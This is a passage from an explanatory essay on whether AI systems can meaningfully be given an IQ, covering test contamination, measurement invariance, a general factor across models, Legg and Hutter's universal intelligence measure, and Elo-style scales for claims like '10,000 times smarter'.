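Keeping questions offline doesn't fully remove the problem. Each test run sends them to the company that operates the model, which could keep them. A model can also learn the type of question without seeing the specific questions on a test. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London quoted in the Hankyung article, points out that IQ tests tend to repeat very similar patterns. People also improve with practice, but a model can practise on millions of puzzles.

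Still, the offline results are the best evidence in this series that models have really improved at such puzzles. The top offline score was 116 in April 2025, 126 that November and 130 in the spring of 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that several versions of GPT-5.6 reached 136 in July 2026, ahead of Claude 5 Fable at 130. By then models had passed 140 on the public test, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026). The gap between the best scores on the two tests is shrinking, but it would shrink even if contamination were as bad as ever, because the top scores on the public test can barely go any higher.

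In 2024, Lott forecast that AI would reach an IQ of 140 in 2026, according to The Deep Dive. AI has reached that score on the public test, but the best score on the offline test by July was four points lower. Even a forecast that gives a score, a date and an existing test needs to specify the version of the test.

### From pictures to words

Ekonomim's ranking lists GPT-5.4 Pro twice, at 145 for the version that received images and 73 for the version that received words. CryptoSlate reported 150 for the same model in the same month, so the model's three scores span 77 points. By Lott's formula, a score of 73 corresponds to nine correct answers, three more than expected from guessing. A fault in the test run seems more likely than a real inability, because the related model GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 139 with images and 133 with words.

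Claude 4.6 Opus had the opposite pattern, scoring 130 in words and 82 in images. A person who scored 130 could join Mensa, while one who scored 82 would be in the bottom eighth of the population. The difference may be shrinking, because ETtoday reported that the image versions of GPT-5.6 also scored 136 offline.

An IQ of 130 on a worded version of Mensa Norway's test compares a model's result on one test with people's results on another. The test's scoring is based on people who saw the puzzles as pictures and had 25 minutes. Most of them would find a grid of shapes much harder to hold in mind from a written description than from a drawing, while many language models handle the description more easily. A real norm for the worded version would require giving it to a few hundred people under the same time limit.

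### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

Jaš (2025) places Tracking AI's scores on the normal curve of human IQ and finds that recent models often land in the top tenth of people. Such a comparison is only valid if the test has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. For a single question, a person and a machine of equal ability should have the same chance of success:

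P(right answer | ability, person) = P(right answer | ability, machine)

If many questions break this rule, equal totals no longer imply equal ability.

One rough check is whether the questions that people find hard are also hard for models. Vocabulary questions fail this check, because people know common words better than rare ones, but models don't seem to. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested models on 184 words, weighted towards rare ones, the rare words were about as easy as the common ones. A large vocabulary is a sign of ability in a person because people see each rare word only a few times and have to work out what it means. A model's training text may contain the same word thousands of times, along with several dictionary definitions. Picture Completion, by contrast, was harder for the models than it is for people. The test is scaled so that the average adult scores 10, and all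 six models scored 1.

A proper statistical test of the equation above would need item-by-item answers from hundreds of people and hundreds of models. There are only a few leading models, and many are versions of one another, so the equation remains an assumption for them.

Scores also depend heavily on which questions a test's designers reject. IQ-test publishers keep questions that distinguish people from one another, while Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, excludes every question that a leading AI model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). OpenAI's o1, which had outscored nine people in ten on Mensa Norway, got 8% on that exam in early 2025.

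Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford, also quoted in the Hankyung article, objects to putting people and AI on one scale. She says cars are faster than people and submarines are better at diving, but that doesn't mean they surpass human intelligence. That is true, though the speeds of cars and runners can still be compared because they are measured in the same unit. Her examples count against treating one ability as general intelligence, but they don't rule out comparing people and models one ability at a time.

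Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims to show by experiment that human tests can't meaningfully measure language models. Reddy gave models questions on four abilities and had each answer marked twice, once by exact match with the expected answer and once by another language model. The two sets of marks correlate at only 0.175. Reddy concludes that giving human intelligence tests to language models is a category error.

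The experiment can't support that, because a low correlation between two ways of marking is a fact about the marking. The marking also looks broken. The abstract gives exact-match accuracy on general knowledge as approaching zero in one sentence and as 100% for every model in the next. In the paper's worked example, a long answer about Paris fails the exact match and the judge accepts it, but in the general knowledge results every answer passes the exact match and the judge awards between 25% and 62%. Reddy calculates that eight perfect scores on 50 questions have a probability of about 10^−120, but that holds only if the models guess each answer with a 50% chance of being right. A bug in the marking code would be a simpler explanation. The judge's instructions, as printed, also award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers.

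The paper's IQs are no better. The formula needs a human average and standard deviation, and Reddy gives no source for either. GPT-5 gets exactly 100.0, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview get 115.0, and Claude 3 Opus gets 85.0, each under two scoring methods, so these look like default values. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 121.4 from one method and 80.7 from the other. The higher figure puts it 21 points above GPT-5, although the judge gave GPT-5 higher marks on all four abilities.

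Reddy also assumes that psychological tests penalise long answers, but the Wechsler manual gives the fuller definition of "gadget" twice the points. Reddy's conclusion may still be right, but the vocabulary and digit span results are much better evidence for it.

### A general factor across models

The best case for giving AI an IQ rests on correlations between test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones, so someone with a large vocabulary is also likely to be good at arithmetic. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or *g*, and an IQ is an estimate of it. If AI models also had a general factor, a model's score on one test would help predict its scores on many others.

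The psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests they chose to cover fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The scores correlated positively and yielded a strong general factor. But the tests were mostly AI benchmarks. One of the three for fluid reasoning was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

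The factor could reflect model size. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had higher general scores, with diminishing returns. It could also reflect the amount and quality of training data, or the habit of preparing models for the same well-known benchmarks. If a researcher tested children aged four to fourteen together on reading, arithmetic and drawing, the scores would correlate strongly, mainly because older children do better at everything. IQ tests avoid this by comparing children of the same age. The 591 models similarly range from very small to very large, so a fairer search for something like *g* would compare models of equal size and equal training. Many open models are also modified copies of a few originals, which leaves far fewer than 591 independent cases.

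Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

Even if the general factor were real, a model could still be much better at some abilities than others. In the Wechsler table above, verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.5 across the six models, yet they differ by 79 points on average. Six models are too few to establish the correlation, but they show that correlated scores can be far apart. A correlation means that models that are better than others at one thing tend to be better at another, but it doesn't measure how good they are at either compared with people.

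Some AI safety researchers argue that AI has no IQ, and that expecting it to have one is dangerous. On this view, a person's IQ is useful because it predicts abilities that nobody has tested yet, and nothing comparable exists for AI. People once considered chess one of the highest forms of thought and expected computers to master art even later. Computers mastered chess decades ago, and by 2023 language models could write passable essays but failed to count the letters in a word. Fine-tuning and outside tools can also give the same model quite different abilities in two products. Someone who waits for AI's "IQ" to reach a certain level before worrying may therefore get no warning.

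Ilić and Gignac's result weakens one part of this argument, because abilities do correlate across models. The main part still holds, because knowing that larger models do better at most things isn't enough to predict which task the next model will be the first to manage. How hard humans find a task has been a poor guide to that.

A general factor also doesn't establish where models belong on the human scale. If IQs were computed with the 591 models as the norm group, a model's 115 would not be comparable to a person's, and it would fall as better models joined the group. Sites that use the human scale disagree about models' scores. In May 2026, the site AI IQ estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's IQ at about 131, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, compared with Tracking AI's 141.

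*What AI scores while we can still keep score*, a 2026 LessWrong post, derives even higher numbers from mathematics contests. About one American in eight million per birth year gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the post converts to a "Math IQ" of 177. AI systems achieved perfect scores there in July 2026, when the best offline puzzle score was 136. But a perfect score is rare partly because few teenagers train for olympiads, and the conversion counts everyone who never entered as having tried and failed.

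### What an IQ of 140 predicts

A person with an IQ of 140 will probably learn a new job quickly and do well on most other mental tests. That inference relies on decades of data linking people's scores to schooling and work, and on each person's abilities being fairly even across different mental tasks.

A model that scores 140 on Mensa Norway will probably solve similar puzzles given in the same format. It is probably also newer than a model that scores 95, and better on most other benchmarks, since scores on the offline test have risen along with results in coding and office work. A five-point difference between two leading models released a few months apart predicts almost nothing, because it can amount to fewer than two puzzles and the models' order may reverse on the offline test.

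The score doesn't measure whether a model gets its facts right, uses tools well or can finish a long project. ETtoday's report on GPT-5.6 gave its score of 136 alongside stories from satisfied developers, including one who used the model to fix a bug she couldn't fix herself. Because people choose which stories to share, these can't show whether the score predicts how well a model does real work. Testing that would require comparing models from the same few months to see whether those with higher offline scores also finish more real tasks.

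An AI system can fail at work because it misunderstands what the user wants. An IQ test can't detect that weakness, because every question comes with clear instructions and one right answer. In his November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's latest model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do.

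## Can "10,000 times smarter" be given a definite meaning?

Son's more recent claim that superintelligence will be 10,000 times smarter than a person doesn't refer to IQ or any other test, so anyone checking it must first decide what the 10,000 multiplies. It could be thinking speed, the number of minds, computing hardware, brain cells or useful output.

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at ordinary tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, compares these improvements to a baker who bakes cakes faster, bakes more of them or bakes better ones.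 "10,000 times faster" and "10,000 times as many" are both clear, but, as the summary points out, it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a factor.

### Thinking speed

A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom as saying that a simulated human brain at that speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Both examples fit the arithmetic, since ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds and a four-hour afternoon would allow about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought. Bostrom also says the mind would see a dropped teacup fall over several hours, which is too long. A cup dropped from a metre lands in 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes as the mind would experience it.

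One argument for this particular number comes from hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, starts from the observation that a transistor can switch about ten million times in the time a neuron takes to fire once. If a computer needs 1,000 switches in a row to reproduce one firing, it can run a digital brain 10,000 times faster than the original. The page treats 1,000 as a generous allowance, and with 100 switches per firing the digital brain would run 100,000 times faster. These figures are possible speeds for a digital brain, assuming someone has already built one with enough hardware to run all its neurons in parallel.

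Faster thinking shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. Suppose that developing a drug takes one year of thought and six years of clinical trials. At 10,000 times the speed, it takes six years and 53 minutes, so the whole project is only 1.17 times faster. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ 10,000)

Here w is the share of the original time spent waiting. If w is 10%, the overall speed-up is just under 10. Waiting for 53 minutes in each year of the original time halves the speed-up from 10,000 to 5,000. A fast mind might plan its experiments well enough to need fewer of them, but then the gain depends on the project and no longer equals the thinking speed.

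Extra thinking time helps little with some problems, even when there is nothing to wait for. If a person could try every setting of 30 on-off switches in a year, a mind 10,000 times faster could try every setting of only 43 in the same time, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Other problems need an idea that the thinker can't form at any speed, just as a goldfish still couldn't play chess if it thought 10,000 times faster.

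*Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion of the same chapter, asks whether quality is just speed. A person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any computer program, so in principle a person can work out anything a cleverer machine can, but very slowly. However, someone would have to supply the program, and finding it may have been the hard part. Quality does reduce to speed in this sense, but the multiple depends on the task. If a language model performs a trillion operations for each word, a person doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years per word, and a person 10,000 times faster would need about three years. For a program that adds two numbers, the multiple would be close to one.

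### Copies

Ten thousand copies of one mind can do 10,000 times as much work if the work splits into independent parts, such as marking exam papers. Most jobs don't split so neatly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where a person working at ten times normal speed finishes ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once finish only a bit sooner than one.

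For hard problems, the value of copies depends on how much they differ. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one of 10,000 copies succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%

That is a huge improvement if someone can recognise the right answer among 10,000 attempts. But if every copy lacks an idea the solution requires, the probability stays at zero.

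The history of science offers rough evidence about the effect of adding minds. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, a reader called PhilGoetz reports measuring scientific output with four lists of significant advances. He found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and he guesses that the number of scientists rose by about as much. If so, multiplying scientists by thousands left the number of major advances about the same. He blames poor organisation, saying that researchers can't read or even notice most of what others publish.

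Other readers suspect that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who works on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, says the first prize-winning experiment was fairly simple and each later one was harder. Another objection is that if extra scientists achieve nothing, cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would do no harm, which is hard to believe. PhilGoetz had not put his analysis online, and a list of "significant" advances may include only a limited number per decade, however many are made. His numbers are therefore weak evidence for the exact rate, though it would be surprising if 10,000 times as many researchers made 10,000 times as many major discoveries, since a discovery such as general relativity can be made only once.

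### Parts

Son's goldfish comparison most likely counts brain cells. People have roughly three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and African elephants have about three times as many as people, so if neuron count measured intelligence, elephants would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage in which Bostrom compares humans with other apes to show that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences, which is almost the opposite of Son's point. If threefold growth was enough to get from chimpanzee-like achievements to human ones, 10,000-fold growth might bring a far greater change, or a much smaller one if the earlier change came mostly from wiring.

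An AI model's parameter count is no better as a measure of intelligence. In 2022, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat the company's older 280-billion-parameter Gopher on most tests, mainly because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on more text.

Engineers can measure a chip's computing power exactly but can only estimate a brain's, commonly at between about 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, so the uncertainty about one person is as large as the gap Son predicts between a person and a superintelligence. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is also the middle estimate for a brain. On that estimate, 10,000 such chips have the computing power of 10,000 people, and several companies have owned that many for years. If "smarter" means having more computing power, Son's prediction has already come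 true, yet nobody thinks those data centres were 10,000 times smarter than a person.

### Output

Output can be counted, so it makes sense to multiply it. A professional translator produces perhaps 2,500 words a day. A language model that writes 100 words a second produces 8.6 million words a day, about 3,500 times as many, and three copies of it produce more than 10,000 times as many. If "10,000 times smarter" refers to the volume of translation, it is therefore a modest claim, at least for clients who accept the model's quality.

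The multiple of machine output over human output differs from task to task. It is far above 10,000 for arithmetic and may still be below one for folding laundry. For the tasks that define a quality superintelligence, which no person can do at all, human output is zero, so the multiple doesn't exist. Measuring output by its price would put all tasks in one unit, but prices fall as supply grows, so 10,000 times as many translations would not sell for 10,000 times as much.

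### The sum of human intelligence

In June 2026 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably surpass the sum of human intelligence within four or five years, as Ratnam (2026) reported. Ratnam's opening paragraph leaves out "the sum of", which makes the prediction billions of times weaker if different people's intelligence can be added together.

Intelligence can't be meaningfully summed across people on the scales that psychologists use. Eight billion people with an average IQ of 100 have a total of 800 billion IQ points. On the equivalent scale of z scores, where the average is zero, their total is zero, so a machine that scored slightly above average would exceed the total for all of humanity.

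In 2024 Musk made a similar prediction, that AI's total computing power would overtake that of all people combined. Computing power can at least be added up. The table shows how many chips this would take, assuming that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and draws 700 watts, and leaving out power for cooling and other equipment.

| Operations per second in one brain | Chips to match 10,000 people | Chips to match 8 billion people | Power for 8 billion people |
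|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 | 80 million | 56 gigawatts |
| 10^15 | 10,000 | 8 billion | 5,600 gigawatts |
| 10^17 | 1 million | 800 billion | 560,000 gigawatts |

The computing power in the first row would use about as much electricity as Germany does. The last row would take about 160 times what all the world's power stations generate, though newer chips do more computing per watt. If AI's total computing power doubled every year, the prediction would come true 13 years later under the last row than under the first. A grader who wanted to score Musk on this wording would have to choose a row first, and would still be judging a prediction about hardware rather than intelligence.

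In a third reading, the sum is what humanity can achieve collectively. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's definition of the term as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Humanity is the obvious comparison. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom refused to count the scientific community as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. But his book includes a stage at which an AI system equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.

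Such a capability isn't the sum of individual people's abilities, because so much of it comes from organisation. Eight billion people who couldn't communicate would never build a telephone. One possible test of the claim is whether AI systems could take over all the intellectual work people now do without a loss of quality. Passing it would be much harder than owning enough chips. Musk was replying to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had just written that human progress depends on resources and opportunities as well as intelligence. An AI system could match humanity's thinking and still produce less if it lacked humanity's farms and factories.

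### A measure that leaves people out

All these readings use a person as the unit. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any system at all. They take it to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

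- π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person. All that matters is which action it takes after any given history.
- μ is an environment. After each action it sends the agent an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on one particular computer, the reference machine.
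- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time, and an agent that guesses at random wins a third of the time. No agent can do better than half, however intelligent it is, so the best possible agent is only 1.5 times as good as a random one in this game.

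The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, if an IQ test question is what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. In their view, an agent that expects the world to be simple should do well on average.

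The resulting ranking is sensible in easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless outside one fairly complex environment. A simple program that remembers which actions brought rewards scores higher because it can learn a little almost anywhere. The highest score goes to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that people might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

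### Why no score can be 10,000 times a person's

The formula has a ceiling. Rewards in an environment total at most 1, so V is at most 1. The weights also total at most 1, because the reference machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of another program. Imagine typing a program by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of typing a particular program of k bits is 2^(−k), and no two programs can come up in the same series of flips, so their chances can't add up to more than 1. Therefore

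Υ(π) ≤ Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × 1 ≤ 1

If a person scores h, no agent can score more than 1/h times as much. A score 10,000 times a person's is possible only if h is below 0.0001.

A person may be unable to score as low as 0.0001, because E includes an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. If the shortest program for that environment has 10 bits, even an agent that does nothing scores at least 2^(−10), or about 0.001, and no agent can be more than 1,024 times as intelligent as that one. With up to 13 bits, every agent scores above 0.0001, so nothing can be 10,000 times smarter than anyone. With a longer program, something might be 10,000 times smarter than a person, but only if the person scores 0.0001 or less.

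Ratios of intelligence scores also depend on where the scale puts zero. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. No agent could then be twice as intelligent as the random one, let alone 10,000 times as intelligent as a person. An approximate test described below gives the random agent zero instead, so a machine could outscore a person by any factor if the person scored just above zero. IQ has the same difficulty because its scale has no true zero.

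### Uncomputable and easy to rig

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their formula to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simple ones more weight. People who write IQ tests choose sequences with simple answers, so an example like 2, 4, 6, 8 doesn't settle whether Occam's razor justifies the weights.

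The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem, because an environment may have a short program on one machine and a long one on another. Changing machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter knew that this could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

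Leike and Hutter proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They imagine an environment where rewards depend only on the agent's first action. An agent that starts with the action AIXI would take never gets any reward, and any other agent always gets the maximum. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε and leaves ε, which can be as small as one likes, for all the others. AIXI then scores at most ε, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. With ε = 1/10,001, an agent that does nothing sensible can be 10,000 times as intelligent, by this measure, as the supposedly perfect AIXI.

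The example is contrived, and Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has a rule that picks out a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 and failed. Requiring that programs translate easily to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

### Two tests called AIQ

Legg and Veness built a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in a tiny programming language with eight basic commands, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent collected. Sampling programs at random removes the need to compute K, because short programs come up more often. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and one bit in each program determined whether their sign was reversed, so a random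 agent averages zero.

Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs, and with long enough trials the agents ranked in the expected order. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, scored highest, although it learned slowly and did less well in shorter trials. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference. That is mildly encouraging, but they tried only one basic machine, and all the agents were simple learning programs.

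Legg and Veness did not test any people. They mention a related experiment with much smaller environments, in which people did no better than a basic learning algorithm. They suspect this was because the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms. If people score about the same as a program of a few dozen lines on some measure, a score many times the human one wouldn't be much of an achievement.

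Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, object that random sampling rarely finds complex environments and that random programs needn't resemble anything in the real world. Their own AIQ uses existing tests and places each one in an imaginary space, with more complex tests further from the centre and dissimilar tests in different directions. Together the tests mark out a shape. The method shrinks this shape according to an agent's performance, and the remaining volume is the agent's score. They demonstrate the method on simple tasks and leave large modern AI systems to future work.

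A volume has a true zero, so one agent's AIQ could meaningfully be 10,000 times another's. How much better the agent would have to perform depends on the number of dimensions. If an agent improves by the same factor on every test, its volume is multiplied by that factor raised to the power of the number of dimensions. Pereyda and Holder cite research that suggests there are eight to ten broad kinds of intelligence, and perhaps as many as 20. In eight dimensions, performing about 3.2 times as well on every test multiplies the volume by 10,000, while in 20 dimensions about 1.6 times as well is enough.

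### One line or many

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no scheme of this kind can work. Like Legg and Hutter, they connect general intelligence with achieving many goals in many environments. But they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight all the goals and environments. A system may score 3.56 under one model and something quite different under an equally plausible one. Without a single scale, they point out, intelligence itself can't grow exponentially, because there is no quantity to plot on the vertical axis.

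Legg and Hutter would answer that their weights aren't arbitrary, since they come from the theory of computation and not from any culture or species. Leike and Hutter's result greatly weakens that answer, because the choice of machine is still open.

A more promising answer avoids weights. If one agent is better than another at everything on a list, it scores higher overall whatever weights are used. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires something close to this, a large advantage in virtually all domains of interest. The restriction to domains of interest is essential, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent is better than another in every computable environment. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. But one agent could be ahead on every item in a list of, say, 50 kinds of work that people care about.

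Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen. They expect AI to remain a "strange" intelligence, far above people in some areas and below them in others, for as long as it is built so differently from a brain. This is a prediction, so the definition of "smarter" can't settle it.

The same approach gives "10,000 times smarter" one definite meaning. If an AI system scores at least 10,000 times as high as a person in every domain on the list, measured from a true zero, then any weighted average of its scores is also at least 10,000 times the person's. But no system can meet this condition if the list includes even one domain where a person already scores close to the maximum. For example, a careful person already never loses at noughts and crosses, and wins half the time at guessing two coins.

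## Which measured scales extend past human performance?

Most AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme) have a maximum score, although it is often higher than any one person could reach. A few scales have no maximum, and on some of those "10,000 times" has an exact meaning.

### Scores with a maximum

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. The scale extends past individual human performance because the questions cover so many specialisms that no one person could answer more than a small share of them. Later models have scored several times the 8% that o1 got in early 2025. However, the exam couldn't distinguish between two models that answered every question correctly, even if their abilities were very different.

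Percentages are also misleading near the top. Going from 50% to 51% reduces the number of mistakes by only 2%, while going from 98% to 99% halves it. On an exam with 2,500 questions, a model that makes one mistake has odds of success of 2,499 to 1, and the exam can't measure higher odds than that.

Test designers can't easily avoid this. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty will separate models near that level very precisely but can't separate the rest. Spreading the questions over a wide range of difficulty covers more models but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier. Benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

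"Levels of AGI", a framework that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, compares AI with people instead of scoring the percentage of questions it answers correctly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the framework's two dimensions as depth (performance on specific tasks) and breadth (generality across tasks). "Emerging" AI is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" AI reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The 2023 paper rated ChatGPT as emerging in general ability and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman at a narrow task.

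The top level of this scale covers any performance better than the best person's. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion is superhuman, and so is a later program that beats the first one in every game. In the framework, superintelligence means superhuman performance across a wide range of tasks, so an AI slightly better than the best people at those tasks would have the same level as one 10,000 times smarter than people, though it is unclear what that multiple would mean.

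*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a scale that deliberately stops at human level. It defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%. Ten abilities, such as general knowledge, working memory and speed, count for ten points each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, with no points for four of the ten abilities, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%.

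A well-educated adult and any superintelligence would both score 100%. The paper says that current AI is far smarter than people on some specific tasks, but a model that knows a thousand times as much as an educated adult still gets ten points for knowledge. That cap makes sense for judging whether AI has reached human level in every area. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the definition names its comparison group precisely but doesn't specify whether a model passes if it needs a person to prompt it.

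Even below the ceiling, how many times as good one model is as another depends on the kind of average used. In general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 100 on four of the five parts and zero on culture, while GPT-5 scored 50 on culture and 100 on the rest. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which is lower when scores are uneven. GPT-5 is 1.1 times as good as GPT-4 by the ordinary average (90 against 80) and 14 times as good by the geometric mean (87.1 against 6.3). The second multiple is mostly an artefact. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and the 6.3 comes from replacing GPT-4's zero with 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would have given GPT-4 about 40.

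### Ratings from wins and losses

Chess players use a scale with no maximum. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, designed it to predict results from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(own rating − opponent's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. After a game, a player who did better than expected gains rating points and the opponent loses some.

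As with IQ, the zero is a convention, so a rating of 3,000 isn't twice as good as 1,500. But a gap of 400 points means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

Item response models, such as the Rasch model for IQ items, use the same curve as Elo ratings, with a question in place of the opponent. Their usual unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. One logit equals 174 Elo points.

On both scales, "10,000 times" can mean that the odds of success are 10,000 times as high. That is four steps of 400 Elo points, or 1,600 points, and in logits it is ln 10,000, or 9.2. What it means for the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

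| Person's chance | Machine's chance at 10,000 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in 10,001 | 50% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 99.999% |

A user might never notice the difference on a task that people already get right nine times in ten, but it would matter a great deal if the task were landing a plane.

The highest chess rating of the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, was 2,882, in 2014, and leading programs are rated about 3,650 on a widely used computer chess list. The gap of roughly 770 points gives the program odds of about 84 to 1. If being 10,000 times better means having odds of 10,000 to 1, a program would need a rating of 4,482 to be 10,000 times better than Carlsen at his best. The best programs are still far below that rating, almost 30 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

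If "10,000 times smarter" meant a gap of 1,600 rating points, it would describe a difference that already exists between human chess players. A rating 1,600 points below Carlsen's peak is 1,282, which is about the level of a casual club player.

The figure of 84 to 1 is rough. Chess programs get their ratings by playing one another, and the best human players no longer play serious matches against them, so nobody has recently checked how the program and human rating lists compare. The real gap could be hundreds of points larger. At a gap of 1,600 points, the weaker player would expect one point in 10,001 games, which is too rare to test directly. Such a gap has to be estimated through players in between. The estimate assumes that if a strong player has odds of 100 to 1 against a middling player, who has the same odds against a weak one, then the strong player has odds of 10,000 to 1 against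 the weak one. That assumption fails completely in a game like rock, paper, scissors.

The game can also limit ratings. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and strong programs already draw most of their games with each other from the normal starting position. A perfect player might therefore outscore them only modestly. Elo ratings for chatbots have a different limit, because they usually come from users voting for the better of two answers. A lead of 1,600 points would require users to prefer one model's answer 10,000 times for every time they preferred the other's. Once both answers are too good for users to judge, their votes can't show which model is better.

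### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An item response model can also combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with 41 of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The calculation resembles the Rasch formula, with one addition:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)))

The slope varies from one benchmark to another. A computer estimates the capabilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that best fit all the results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it.

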